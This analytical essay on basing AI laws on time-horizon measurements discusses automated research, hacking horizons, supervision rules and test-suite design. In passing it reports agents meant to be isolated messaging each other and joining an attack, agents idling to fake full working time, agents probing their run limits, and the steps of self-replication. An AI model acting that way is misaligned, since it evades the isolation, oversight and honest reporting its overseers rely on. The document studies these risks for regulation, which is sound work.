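METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold. It based this on the current pace and on what it expected from its next models, and was still evaluating how to respond.

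A law could adopt such a threshold, but it would be slow to work. A change in the pace of progress shows up only after several models, and METR's confidence interval still extended well to either side of 2 after a year of data. The regulator would also need regular access to a company's most sensitive records. Evaluators can estimate a time horizon within weeks of a model's completion. A threshold measured in hours appeals to a legislature because it might give earlier warning of the same danger.

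### Whether a horizon would have given warning

METR's speed-up starts in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. A legislator looking back at these dates might conclude that the danger begins at a horizon of about five hours.

That reading has two problems. METR attributes much of the acceleration in late 2025 to causes other than AI and estimates that AI's share grew over the following year, so AI-driven acceleration has no clear starting date to match with a horizon. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 27 minutes at an 80% success rate, about the same as older models. A law based on 80% reliability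 would have registered almost no change when progress began to speed up.

The people who knew the horizon figures best did not predict what METR found. According to the newsletter thezvi, METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. If a particular horizon reliably signalled a doubling, these researchers were well placed to notice it.

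Horizons were also hard to forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the top horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

The models that were speeding up Anthropic's research by October were not on public sale. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. They are Models 2, 3 and 4 in METR's study. In a chart that Naam reproduces, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimates that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But he derived this estimate from AECI, the index METR used to detect the acceleration, so it isn't independent evidence that a long horizon caused the acceleration.

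With these reservations, the record suggests a range of roughly 12 to 40 hours. METR judged that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low when models had a 50% horizon of around 12 hours. By the time the strongest models had reached perhaps 30 to 40 hours, Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. A government could reasonably require companies to report on their internal research from around 12 hours, but a ban at that point would rest on the experience of one company, much of which is secret.

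### Judgement, agents and money

The strongest reason to doubt the whole band is that research requires more than completing tasks. A researcher has to choose a promising question and recognise when a result is misleading, and few tests can score this automatically. In METR's November update, AI systems were much weaker on tasks that required such judgement than on coding. Even within its laboratory's everyday work, OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents also have trouble planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

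Trying many ideas can partly make up for poor judgement. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues had found very promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at a time and seeing which ones worked. If an experiment takes almost no human effort, a laboratory can rely less on choosing well beforehand. A company could therefore speed up its research with systems that have poor judgement, provided people still make the important decisions and there are enough chips to run all the attempts.

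This makes the number of agents, and the money behind them, as important as the horizon of any one agent. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Two companies with the same model, and so the same horizon, could progress at very different speeds if only one could afford to spend this much. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's, which rules out only faster growth in training compute.

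Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with delegation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023, including METR's 50% horizon. The cause seems to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Here a new training technique raised the horizons, and their faster rise was a result of progress that had already sped up.

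Self-reported productivity is no better a guide. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet METR put the factor for the company's overall progress at about 2. A regulator who wanted to know whether research was accelerating would learn more from the pace of progress and the amount of computing agents use than from the horizon alone. The regulator could best use the horizon here to decide which companies must report those figures.

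### Cyberattacks and self-replication

An attacker needs to succeed only once, which changes what a given horizon means. Take the agent with a 12-hour horizon whose success curve gives it a one-in-three chance at a 40-hour task. If breaking into a company's network is a task of that length, and the agent attacks five companies whose defences are unrelated, its chance of getting into at least one is

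$$1 - (1 - 0.33)^5 \approx 0.86$$

Attacking the same company five times could help much less than attacking five different ones, because repeated runs at one task tend to end alike. An attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can avoid this by changing targets. A limit based on the 50% horizon would therefore understate the danger from criminals who attack many companies, though it might fairly measure the danger to one well-defended target.

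A horizon measured on one agent at a time would not capture what many agents can do together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A horizon measured this way would also miss harm from large numbers of short tasks. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers. Finding each flaw may be a fairly short task, but together the flaws give attackers many ways in. A single general limit is even less suitable because a system's horizon on cyber work can differ from its horizon on other software tasks.

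Self-replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without permission. It would have to obtain its own model files, find or pay for suitable chips, set itself up and avoid detection. Each of these might be a task of hours or days, but continuing to run for months would require a long series of mostly routine tasks.

Whether such a system spreads depends on how many new copies each copy makes before someone shuts it down. If a copy can make *m* attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, the number of copies tends to grow when

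$$m \times p > 1$$

An agent with a 12-hour horizon has about a 17% chance of completing a task that would take a person a month. If copying itself were a task of that length, each copy would need to make six attempts before being removed for the number of copies to grow. If copying took a person only four hours, the agent's chance would be 66%, and two attempts would be enough. This calculation assumes that attempts fail independently, but a single effective defence, such as strict identity checks by cloud providers, could make them all fail together. The horizon at which replication becomes dangerous therefore depends heavily on how quickly people find and remove the copies. A legislature could raise that horizon by improving these defences, without changing the AI.

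## Task length in human hours or time left unsupervised

The danger from a self-copying system depends partly on how long it runs before anyone notices. A time horizon doesn't measure that, because it is based on how long tasks take humans. A legislator worried about AI working unsupervised for days may be thinking of how long the system runs before a person checks its work. Both quantities are measured in hours, so a bill could easily confuse them.

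An agent's running time is often much shorter than its task's length in human hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go and need to look up less. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they depend on which company runs the model and how the agent is set up.

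An agent's running time can also be much longer than the time a human needs. In a Google experiment, four agents based on the company's Gemini 4 Argon model took 27 hours to finish the video game Minecraft without human help, while practised human players can finish it in a few hours. The agents died 605 times on the way, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*. This was only one game, on the easy setting, as KultureGeek's *Des agents IA de Google ont fini Minecraft tout seuls* points out, but it shows how an agent can make up for clumsiness with persistence. More generally, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run is often a sign of error.

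### Two draft definitions

A rule about task length might read:

> A long-task system is an AI system whose estimated success rate in the official test is at least 50% on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

A rule about running time might read:

> No one may let an AI system act for more than eight hours unless a person has reviewed its actions and had the chance to stop it.

A coding agent might have a 50% horizon of 12 hours and work six times as fast as a skilled person. The task-length rule would cover this agent everywhere, even when a programmer is watching it. The running-time rule would allow a programmer to give it a 12-hour task at nine in the morning and check the result at eleven. But it would forbid leaving the same agent to check a server every minute over a weekend, although each check would take a person only seconds.

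The running-time rule also permits more work as agents get faster. An agent that works *s* times as fast as a person, and goes *L* hours between checks, gets through about

$$W = s \times L$$

hours of human work in that time. For the agent above, eight hours alone amounts to 48 hours of human work. It would probably fail at a single task of that length, but it could attempt four 12-hour tasks and expect to complete about two. Anthropic offers a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times faster than the normal one. If the whole agent sped up that much, it could do 120 hours of work within the same legal limit, with no change in its time horizon.

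Running several agents at once has the same effect. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. By October its agents were running for 5.7 such days per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 46 agent-hours a day for each researcher, more than anyone could follow live, even if no single agent ran for more than an hour. A rule based on running time would need to count the agents as well as the hours.

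The two rules also place duties on different people. A developer can test for task length before releasing a model, but running time depends on what each customer does with it. A legislature could use the time horizon to decide which systems need supervision and the running time to decide how often someone must check them.

### How long agents run in practice

The most detailed public data on running time come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and through its API, which customers use to build Claude into their own software. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it.

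The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns quickly grew longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. That figure then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests the drop was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

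These figures are much smaller than METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but Anthropic warns against comparing them directly. METR's figure measures how long tasks take humans, and it comes from runs without human interaction, while Claude Code users can interrupt Claude and Claude can stop to ask them questions.

Anthropic nevertheless concludes that people give its models less independence than the models could handle. The longest turns grew steadily longer, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were learning to trust the tool. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This evidence is indirect, since users were also changing the tasks they gave Claude.

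An eight-hour limit on running time would have affected almost none of these sessions, but the same limit on task length would have covered Claude Opus 4.6 from its release in February. The turn data come from interactive use of one product, mostly for software. Long unattended runs are more likely through the API, where Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into one session. A regulator enforcing a running-time rule would therefore need records from whoever operates the agent, because the company supplying the model may not have them.

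The law would also have to define supervision. New Claude Code users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that laws should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and step in, rather than require approval of every action. The company has a commercial interest in light rules, but its data suggest that some users who stop approving each step are still watching.

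A daily check is harder to classify. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day project in which an agent reproduced a published machine-learning result while a person checked in once a day. The agent woke 211 times to review progress and decide what to do next, and it referred 25 questions to the person. A running-time rule should limit the longest planned gap between the person's checks, which was about one day here, rather than the length of the project. But the person mostly read the agent's reports and answered its questions, so if the agent had misunderstood its own results, the daily check might not have revealed the mistake.

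### Horizons on companies' own work

OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks can be converted into rough time horizons. For its September 2026 report, the company used an AI agent to judge whether researchers' requests had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. It left out requests with uncertain outcomes. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

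In OpenAI's November figures, the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. These rates and those for two-to-four-hour tasks are enough to draw a rough success curve with the time horizon formula, placing each group at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
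| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than the four-month doubling on METR's chart, but the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and held the 80% horizon down. The 80% figures are much less certain because they lie well below two hours, the short end of the data. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the improvement may not come from better models.

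Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, DeepMind's 217-page safety report on the model assesses how far AI has automated machine-learning research inside the company.

### The thirtyfold gap

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compares these internal figures with benchmark-based estimates. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. If he is right, a law that based its limit on a benchmark would greatly overstate what the systems can do in ordinary work.

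The benchmark side of his comparison is not a direct measurement. Naam relies on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a model with an index score of *E*₀ has a horizon of *H*₀, a model with a score of *E* should have a horizon of

$$H = H_0 \times 2^{(E - E_0)/5}$$

An error of five points would therefore double or halve the estimate. The rule comes from models that METR has tested and must be extrapolated to the newest systems. To see how much this matters, one can replace the reconstructed estimate with the four-hour 80% horizon that Naam's chart shows for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR did test.

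| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on internal work | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Benchmark-based estimate | about 9 hours | about 6 hours |
| Naam's ratio | 33 | 41 |
| Ratio if the benchmark figure were 4 hours | 15 | 27 |

Even if models had not improved since early 2026, which is unlikely, the gap would still be large, so the reconstruction can't explain most of it.

Differences in how the tasks were chosen could explain more. METR writes self-contained tasks with a clear result, while OpenAI's sample consists of whatever researchers requested. Some of those requests may be impossible as written, which matters especially at an 80% success rate. If a tenth were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if a fifth were, it would have to complete all the others. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for this and says that the remaining uncertainty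 doesn't change his conclusions much. He doesn't adjust Google's figure for it.

The largest open question is whose time the hours represent. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers in Kwa and colleagues' comparison. OpenAI describes its measure as "the estimated time a human would take". If that human is an OpenAI researcher who knows the project, a task OpenAI rates at 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors one to five hours. Dividing Naam's ratios by 5 to 18 would then leave a gap of roughly 2 to 8 times. If OpenAI is already estimating a newcomer's time, the whole gap remains. Naam acknowledges a tenfold difference of this kind but treats it as only part of the explanation.

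METR and OpenAI also judge success differently. METR mostly uses programs to score tasks, while OpenAI uses a classifier to judge whether an agent did what a researcher wanted. In METR (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests for 38% of a set of real software issues, but none of the solutions that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge into the project. A stricter standard of success would make internal horizons shorter even if the agents were equally capable.

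Naam is therefore right about the direction of the gap, but its size depends heavily on an assumption about human time that OpenAI could settle by timing some of its own researchers. He also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did. The rough curves above support this at 80% but show much faster growth at 50%.

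A legislator shouldn't replace benchmark horizons with internal ones, because the company chooses the tasks, runs the classifier and estimates the human time. Its researchers could also lower the result just by delegating harder work. Internal figures are more useful for checking what a benchmark limit means in practice. An eight-hour benchmark limit may allow a system that can reliably do only a few minutes of a researcher's work, or one that can do an hour or two.

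### Whether agents keep to a time limit

An operator could try to obey a running-time rule by telling the agent when to stop. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether that works. The researchers asked agents to work on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, each for a full stated period of about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted every task three times, with a different requested duration each time, while a timer outside its workspace recorded how long it ran. The agents were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's Codex software, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code.

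| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Typical miss | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task needed, however long it was told to run. It usually ran past the shortest requested times and stopped early on the longest, where its median running time was 0.3 times the requested time. It followed time instructions better on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. The difference between the models remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on a smaller set of tasks, so it comes mainly from the models, not the software around them.

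Under a legal time limit, only running over is a problem. Astra exceeded the requested time by more than 5% in 34% of its runs, usually by a small amount and mostly on the shortest requests. Fable did so in 41%. However, the agents were told to keep working for a full period, not to stop before a deadline, so these results don't show how often an agent would break an explicit limit.

An agent can also run for the requested time without working for all of it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs and found 14 in which the agent appeared to finish and then deliberately slept until the time was up. An inspector who looked only at the clock would count those hours of waiting as autonomous work.

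Agents are also unreliable at estimating their own running time. When they were asked afterwards how long a run had taken, Astra's typical error was 2.5 times as large without clues about time in the record, and Sol's was five times as large. Some agents may even investigate their time limits. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents, believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs, that used an outside signal to probe when their runs would end. An operator who has to prove compliance would need a timer that the agent can't alter and a mechanism that stops the agent when the time runs out.

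## One number or one for each kind of work

A rule about task length also has to specify the kind of task, because an agent's time horizon on software problems can differ from its horizon on contracts, spreadsheets or hacking. If a law specified only a number of hours, each laboratory could choose the kind of work used to test its agents.

METR made the first broad comparison between domains in July 2025. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing broadly similar doubling rates across nine benchmark domains. The horizons themselves were far apart. METR (2026) wrote in January that they differ between domains "by orders of magnitude", and it expects a spread of several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the spread were three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, an agent with a 12-hour horizon in its best field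 would have a 43-second horizon in its worst.

AI systems' skills can be uneven even on tasks that take people minutes. In 2025, METR estimated o3's time horizon on software tasks at 110 minutes, but leading AI systems scored under 5% that year on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. According to Margondai and colleagues, people succeeded in 62% of their attempts at these puzzles and typically needed 2.2 minutes. Such gaps can shrink quickly. On GAIA, a 2023 test of questions that are simple for people, humans scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, but later agents have done far better. A statute that listed AI's current strengths and weaknesses would soon be out of date.

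### Horizons for hacking

Cybersecurity has some of the best horizon data outside general software, and long horizons in this field have an obvious link to harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures horizons on a collection of narrow hacking tasks. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It measures the horizon at 80% success and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

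Those 16 minutes are for 80% success, whereas METR's usual, much longer figures are for 50%. On METR's success curve, 16 minutes at 80% corresponds to 64 minutes at 50% if the slope β is 1, and to 2 hours 41 minutes if β is 0.6. A law with separate limits for software and hacking would have to use the same success rate for both, or nobody could tell which limit was stricter.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. If a law set a limit at eight times the current best horizon, which is three doublings away, the revision would cut the expected time to reach it from 24 months to about 14.

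Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI says it can't yet tell whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Part of the difficulty is that the tasks are now too easy. The longest takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons. A legal limit of 24 hours for hacking would therefore be unenforceable with this suite.

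AISI also runs two longer exercises, which it calls cyber ranges, where a model attacks a small simulated company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on one range in six of ten attempts. It completed the other range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them. AISI doesn't calculate a horizon from only two ranges, but the results suggest that success on its narrow tasks carries over to longer attacks, at least against easy targets.

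Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, has independently measured time horizons for offensive hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study involved ten professional security experts and a budget of two million tokens per task. Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours. The study found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024.

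METR tested Opus 4.6 on software at the same success rate and got 12 hours, so the two results can be compared directly. The model's hacking horizon was about a quarter of its software horizon. However, METR's range for the software figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the software horizon could be anywhere from under 2 to about 20 times the hacking horizon.

The gap may have been wider a year earlier. Peters (2025), whose work led to the founding of Lyptus, applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks with tasks of half a second to 25 hours. In mid-2025 the best models had a horizon of 6 minutes, about one-eighteenth of o3's software horizon. But Peters later listed the study's weaknesses, including that it gave models only one attempt at each task, so better testing could explain much of the apparent narrowing.

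### Horizons for everyone else's work

It is unclear whether a time horizon means anything for most other occupations. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) selected the tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 wrote a realistic example of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered the examples in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A grade of 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits, and the researchers counted that as success.

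The models succeeded 60% of the time. Across more than 60,000 graded answers, the chance of success was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for a task ten times as long. When Mertens and colleagues refitted the data from Kwa and colleagues' paper, they got a curve four times as steep.

Because the curve is so flat, the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues publish for all 41 models together give a 50% horizon of roughly 100 hours of human work and an 80% horizon of about three seconds, which is shorter than any real task in the survey. The best models of each period did better, but even their 80% horizon never went above about five minutes. These models therefore seem far stronger at general text work than at software at a 50% success rate, but weaker at 80%, where METR's software horizons in late 2025 were around half an hour. If a law relied on a system's "strongest" field, that field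 would depend on the success rate used.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relationship between success and duration is "not portable across labor market domains". Success fell measurably with task length in 11 of 22 groups of occupations, most steeply in personal care and in architecture and engineering. In the other 11, they could not distinguish the slope from zero. Where the curve is flat, it never crosses 50%, so there is no horizon to report. In legal work, models succeeded 49.8% of the time regardless of task length, so a gain of one percentage point could change the horizon from zero to unlimited.

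The same problem distorts doubling times. Suppose that a tenfold longer task lowers the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds) by *b*, and that each month of newer models raises them by *g*. The horizon at any fixed success rate then doubles every

$$\frac{b \times \log_{10} 2}{g}$$

months. Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months, which sounds much faster than anything in software. But *b* is only 0.27 in their data. With the steeper slope from their refit of the software data, 1.08, exactly the same monthly improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. They therefore prefer to report the change in success rates, which rose from 60% to 70% on 90-minute tasks between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. A regulator comparing doubling times between fields should do the same.

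The flatness may come partly from the survey's design. The researchers show that errors in workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large, typically 5.5-fold, to explain the whole difference from software. They think the more likely reason is that office and professional tasks have many acceptable answers, while a program either works or doesn't. But each example was about 150 words long and contained everything needed to answer it. In an ordinary job, a good part of a four-day task is spent finding that information, opening files and asking colleagues. Without those steps, a long task may not be much harder than a short one.

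Newer tests include more of that work. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) gives agents long tasks in office software and grades the finished document, however the agent produced it. Each task comes with an estimate of the human labour time and a price. Evaluators could use those times to fit a success curve for office work, as METR does for software, and see whether success falls steeply enough as tasks get longer to give a usable horizon.

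### Four ways to write the rule

A legislature can write the rule in at least four ways. It can set one limit on the software horizon and use that as a proxy for every other field. It can test several fields and apply the limit to whichever horizon is highest. It can combine the horizons into a weighted average. Or it can set a separate limit for each field it considers dangerous and no limit for the others.

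One system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours in software, 2 hours in hacking and 20 minutes in office work. The table adds two more systems with the same three horizons matched to different kinds of work, one best at hacking and the other at office work. The limits and most of the horizons in the table are invented.

| | Coding system | Hacking system | Office system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software horizon** | 12 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
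| **Hacking horizon** | 2 hours | 12 hours | 20 minutes |
| **Office horizon** | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 12 hours |
| Rule 1: software over 8 hours | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Rule 2: highest horizon over 8 hours | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Rule 3: average horizon over 8 hours | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Rule 4: software over 24 hours or hacking over 1 hour | Caught | Caught | Missed |

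The average here is a geometric mean, the method METR uses to combine human times. With weights *w* that add up to 1, it is

$$H = h_{\text{software}}^{\,w_1} \times h_{\text{hacking}}^{\,w_2} \times h_{\text{office}}^{\,w_3}$$

With equal weights, this gives exactly 2 hours for all three systems. Lowering the limit to one hour would cover all three, and no limit could separate the hacking system from the office one. An ordinary average has the same problem, because it gives 4 hours 47 minutes for each system.

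Averaging also makes the limit easy for developers to evade. If the coding system got eight times worse at office work, its average would fall by half, although it would be no less dangerous. If it instead got eight times better at hacking, its average would only double to 4 hours, still within the limit. Legislators could give hacking half of the total weight, which would put the three systems at 2.0, 3.1 and 1.3 hours. But if they are worried about hacking, it would be simpler to test hacking alone.

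*The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises a more basic objection to averaging hours across fields. It compares digging a canal across Mexico with persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine, and doubts that the same unit of time can measure both kinds of difficulty. It accepts that horizons might still track progress towards particular capabilities, which is all the fourth rule requires.

Applying the limit to the highest horizon is the cautious choice, and it would catch a specialist system in any field the government tests. But it treats every field as equally dangerous. According to figures from Mertens and colleagues, an 8-hour limit at 50% success would already have caught ordinary chatbots from 2025 for their general text work. Testing more fields also raises the chance of a mistake. If every test had a 5% chance of wrongly putting a harmless system over the limit, and the errors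 were independent, a system tested in ten fields would have about a 40% chance of being wrongly caught at least once.

### Whether software can stand in for the rest

The best argument for a single software limit is that horizons in different fields have risen together. If the hacking horizon were always a quarter of the software horizon, a government worried about three-hour hacking tasks could set a 12-hour software limit and never run a hacking test. AISI's comparison gives this some support. From METR's results, AISI calculates that 80% software horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for hacking. A single limit is also far easier to explain and cheaper to administer, and software has the largest stock of timed tasks.

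Even a small drift in the ratio can make this go wrong, though. Suppose software horizons double every 4.2 months. If hacking horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI found, the ratio of software to hacking horizons grows about 1.2-fold in a year. If they double every 5.7 months, as Lyptus found, it grows about 1.7-fold. In both cases the software limit would become stricter than the government intended. Models like Mythos Preview, which jumped ahead on hacking, could push the ratio the other way and make the limit too loose.

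A trend across the best general models is also a poor guide to any one system. Clark quotes Lyptus's finding that GLM-5, a model anyone can download, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models on hacking. At the recent pace, hacking horizons double in that time, so such a model would have roughly half the leaders' horizon. Anyone could train it further on hacking alone, which might barely change its software horizon. Rule 1 would not cover the resulting model, just as it does not cover the hacking system in the table.

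Developers could also distort the ratio. If they train hard on the kinds of task that METR measures, the software figure overstates a system's ability elsewhere. To stay under a legal limit, they could instead hold back a system's software ability while improving abilities the legal test doesn't cover. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the time horizons of the best 2025 models fell. With so few tasks, modest targeted training might have changed the result noticeably.

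METR's suite includes cybersecurity and reasoning tasks as well as software tasks, so a limit based on its single number wouldn't measure software ability alone. That number is already a weighted average, and nobody chose the weights with public safety in mind.

Separate limits avoid most of this, but a government has to pay for a test in every field it names. Each field needs its own tasks and experts who are timed doing them, and good tasks can run out quickly, as they have in hacking. For any new horizon benchmark, Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Results from Mertens and colleagues suggest that many fields would fail that check. The government would also have to define the boundaries between fields, because finding a bug is ordinary software work but exploiting it is an attack.

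These costs are a reason to set very few separate limits. Software and hacking are the obvious candidates, since both have timed tasks and success rates that fall steeply enough with task length to give a horizon, and they are relevant to AI research and cyberattacks. A government could use the software limit to decide which developers must submit a system for testing, and a lower hacking limit to decide what safeguards the system needs. It would still have to test some systems below the software limit, chosen at random or after a tip-off, to find those that are good at hacking but not at software.

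## Building and guarding the official test suite

Each limit that a legislature sets needs an official task suite to measure systems against, and the contents of that suite can change a system's horizon by hours. METR's January 2026 revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. It raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half and Claude Opus 4.5's estimate from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid criteria for choosing them.

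Researchers can accept a small shift in what a test suite measures if the revised suite is better. But a company that lost its licence after a revision would ask why the regulator chose those tasks, so the regulator needs to be able to justify its choices before it writes any tasks.

### Choosing what the tasks stand for

A regulator could start by defining the work its test suite should represent. It might declare, for example, that its software suite represents self-contained jobs that companies pay professionals to do, each taking between one minute and 500 hours. It could collect records of such jobs from freelance platforms, employers and security firms, group them by length, and draw the same number at random from each group. Statisticians could then estimate how much the measured time horizon depends on which jobs were drawn, and developers would find it harder to claim that officials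 had picked tasks to suit themselves.

Many of the jobs drawn would make poor tests. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, goals can change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good. If a regulator drew 400 jobs and could turn only 100 into tests, its horizon would cover only the quarter of the work that was easiest to convert. The regulator should therefore publish how many jobs it rejected, and why.

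Each remaining job needs instructions, starting files and a scorer, and these are easy to get wrong. METR's revision removed or changed 68 of the 170 tasks in its first suite (40%), usually because of confusing instructions, scorer errors, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. In 26 cases METR changed the human time. Such fixes are routine in research, but in a legal test every fault is a possible ground for appeal, so people and several AI systems should try each task before it counts towards a result.

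### Who sets the human times

Nathan Witkin criticized both METR's tasks and its testers in Transformer. Kwa and colleagues at METR had already listed five ways in which the tasks differ from real work: a program scores them, the agent works alone, resources are rarely scarce, one mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. They had also scored the tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors. No model passed more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result.

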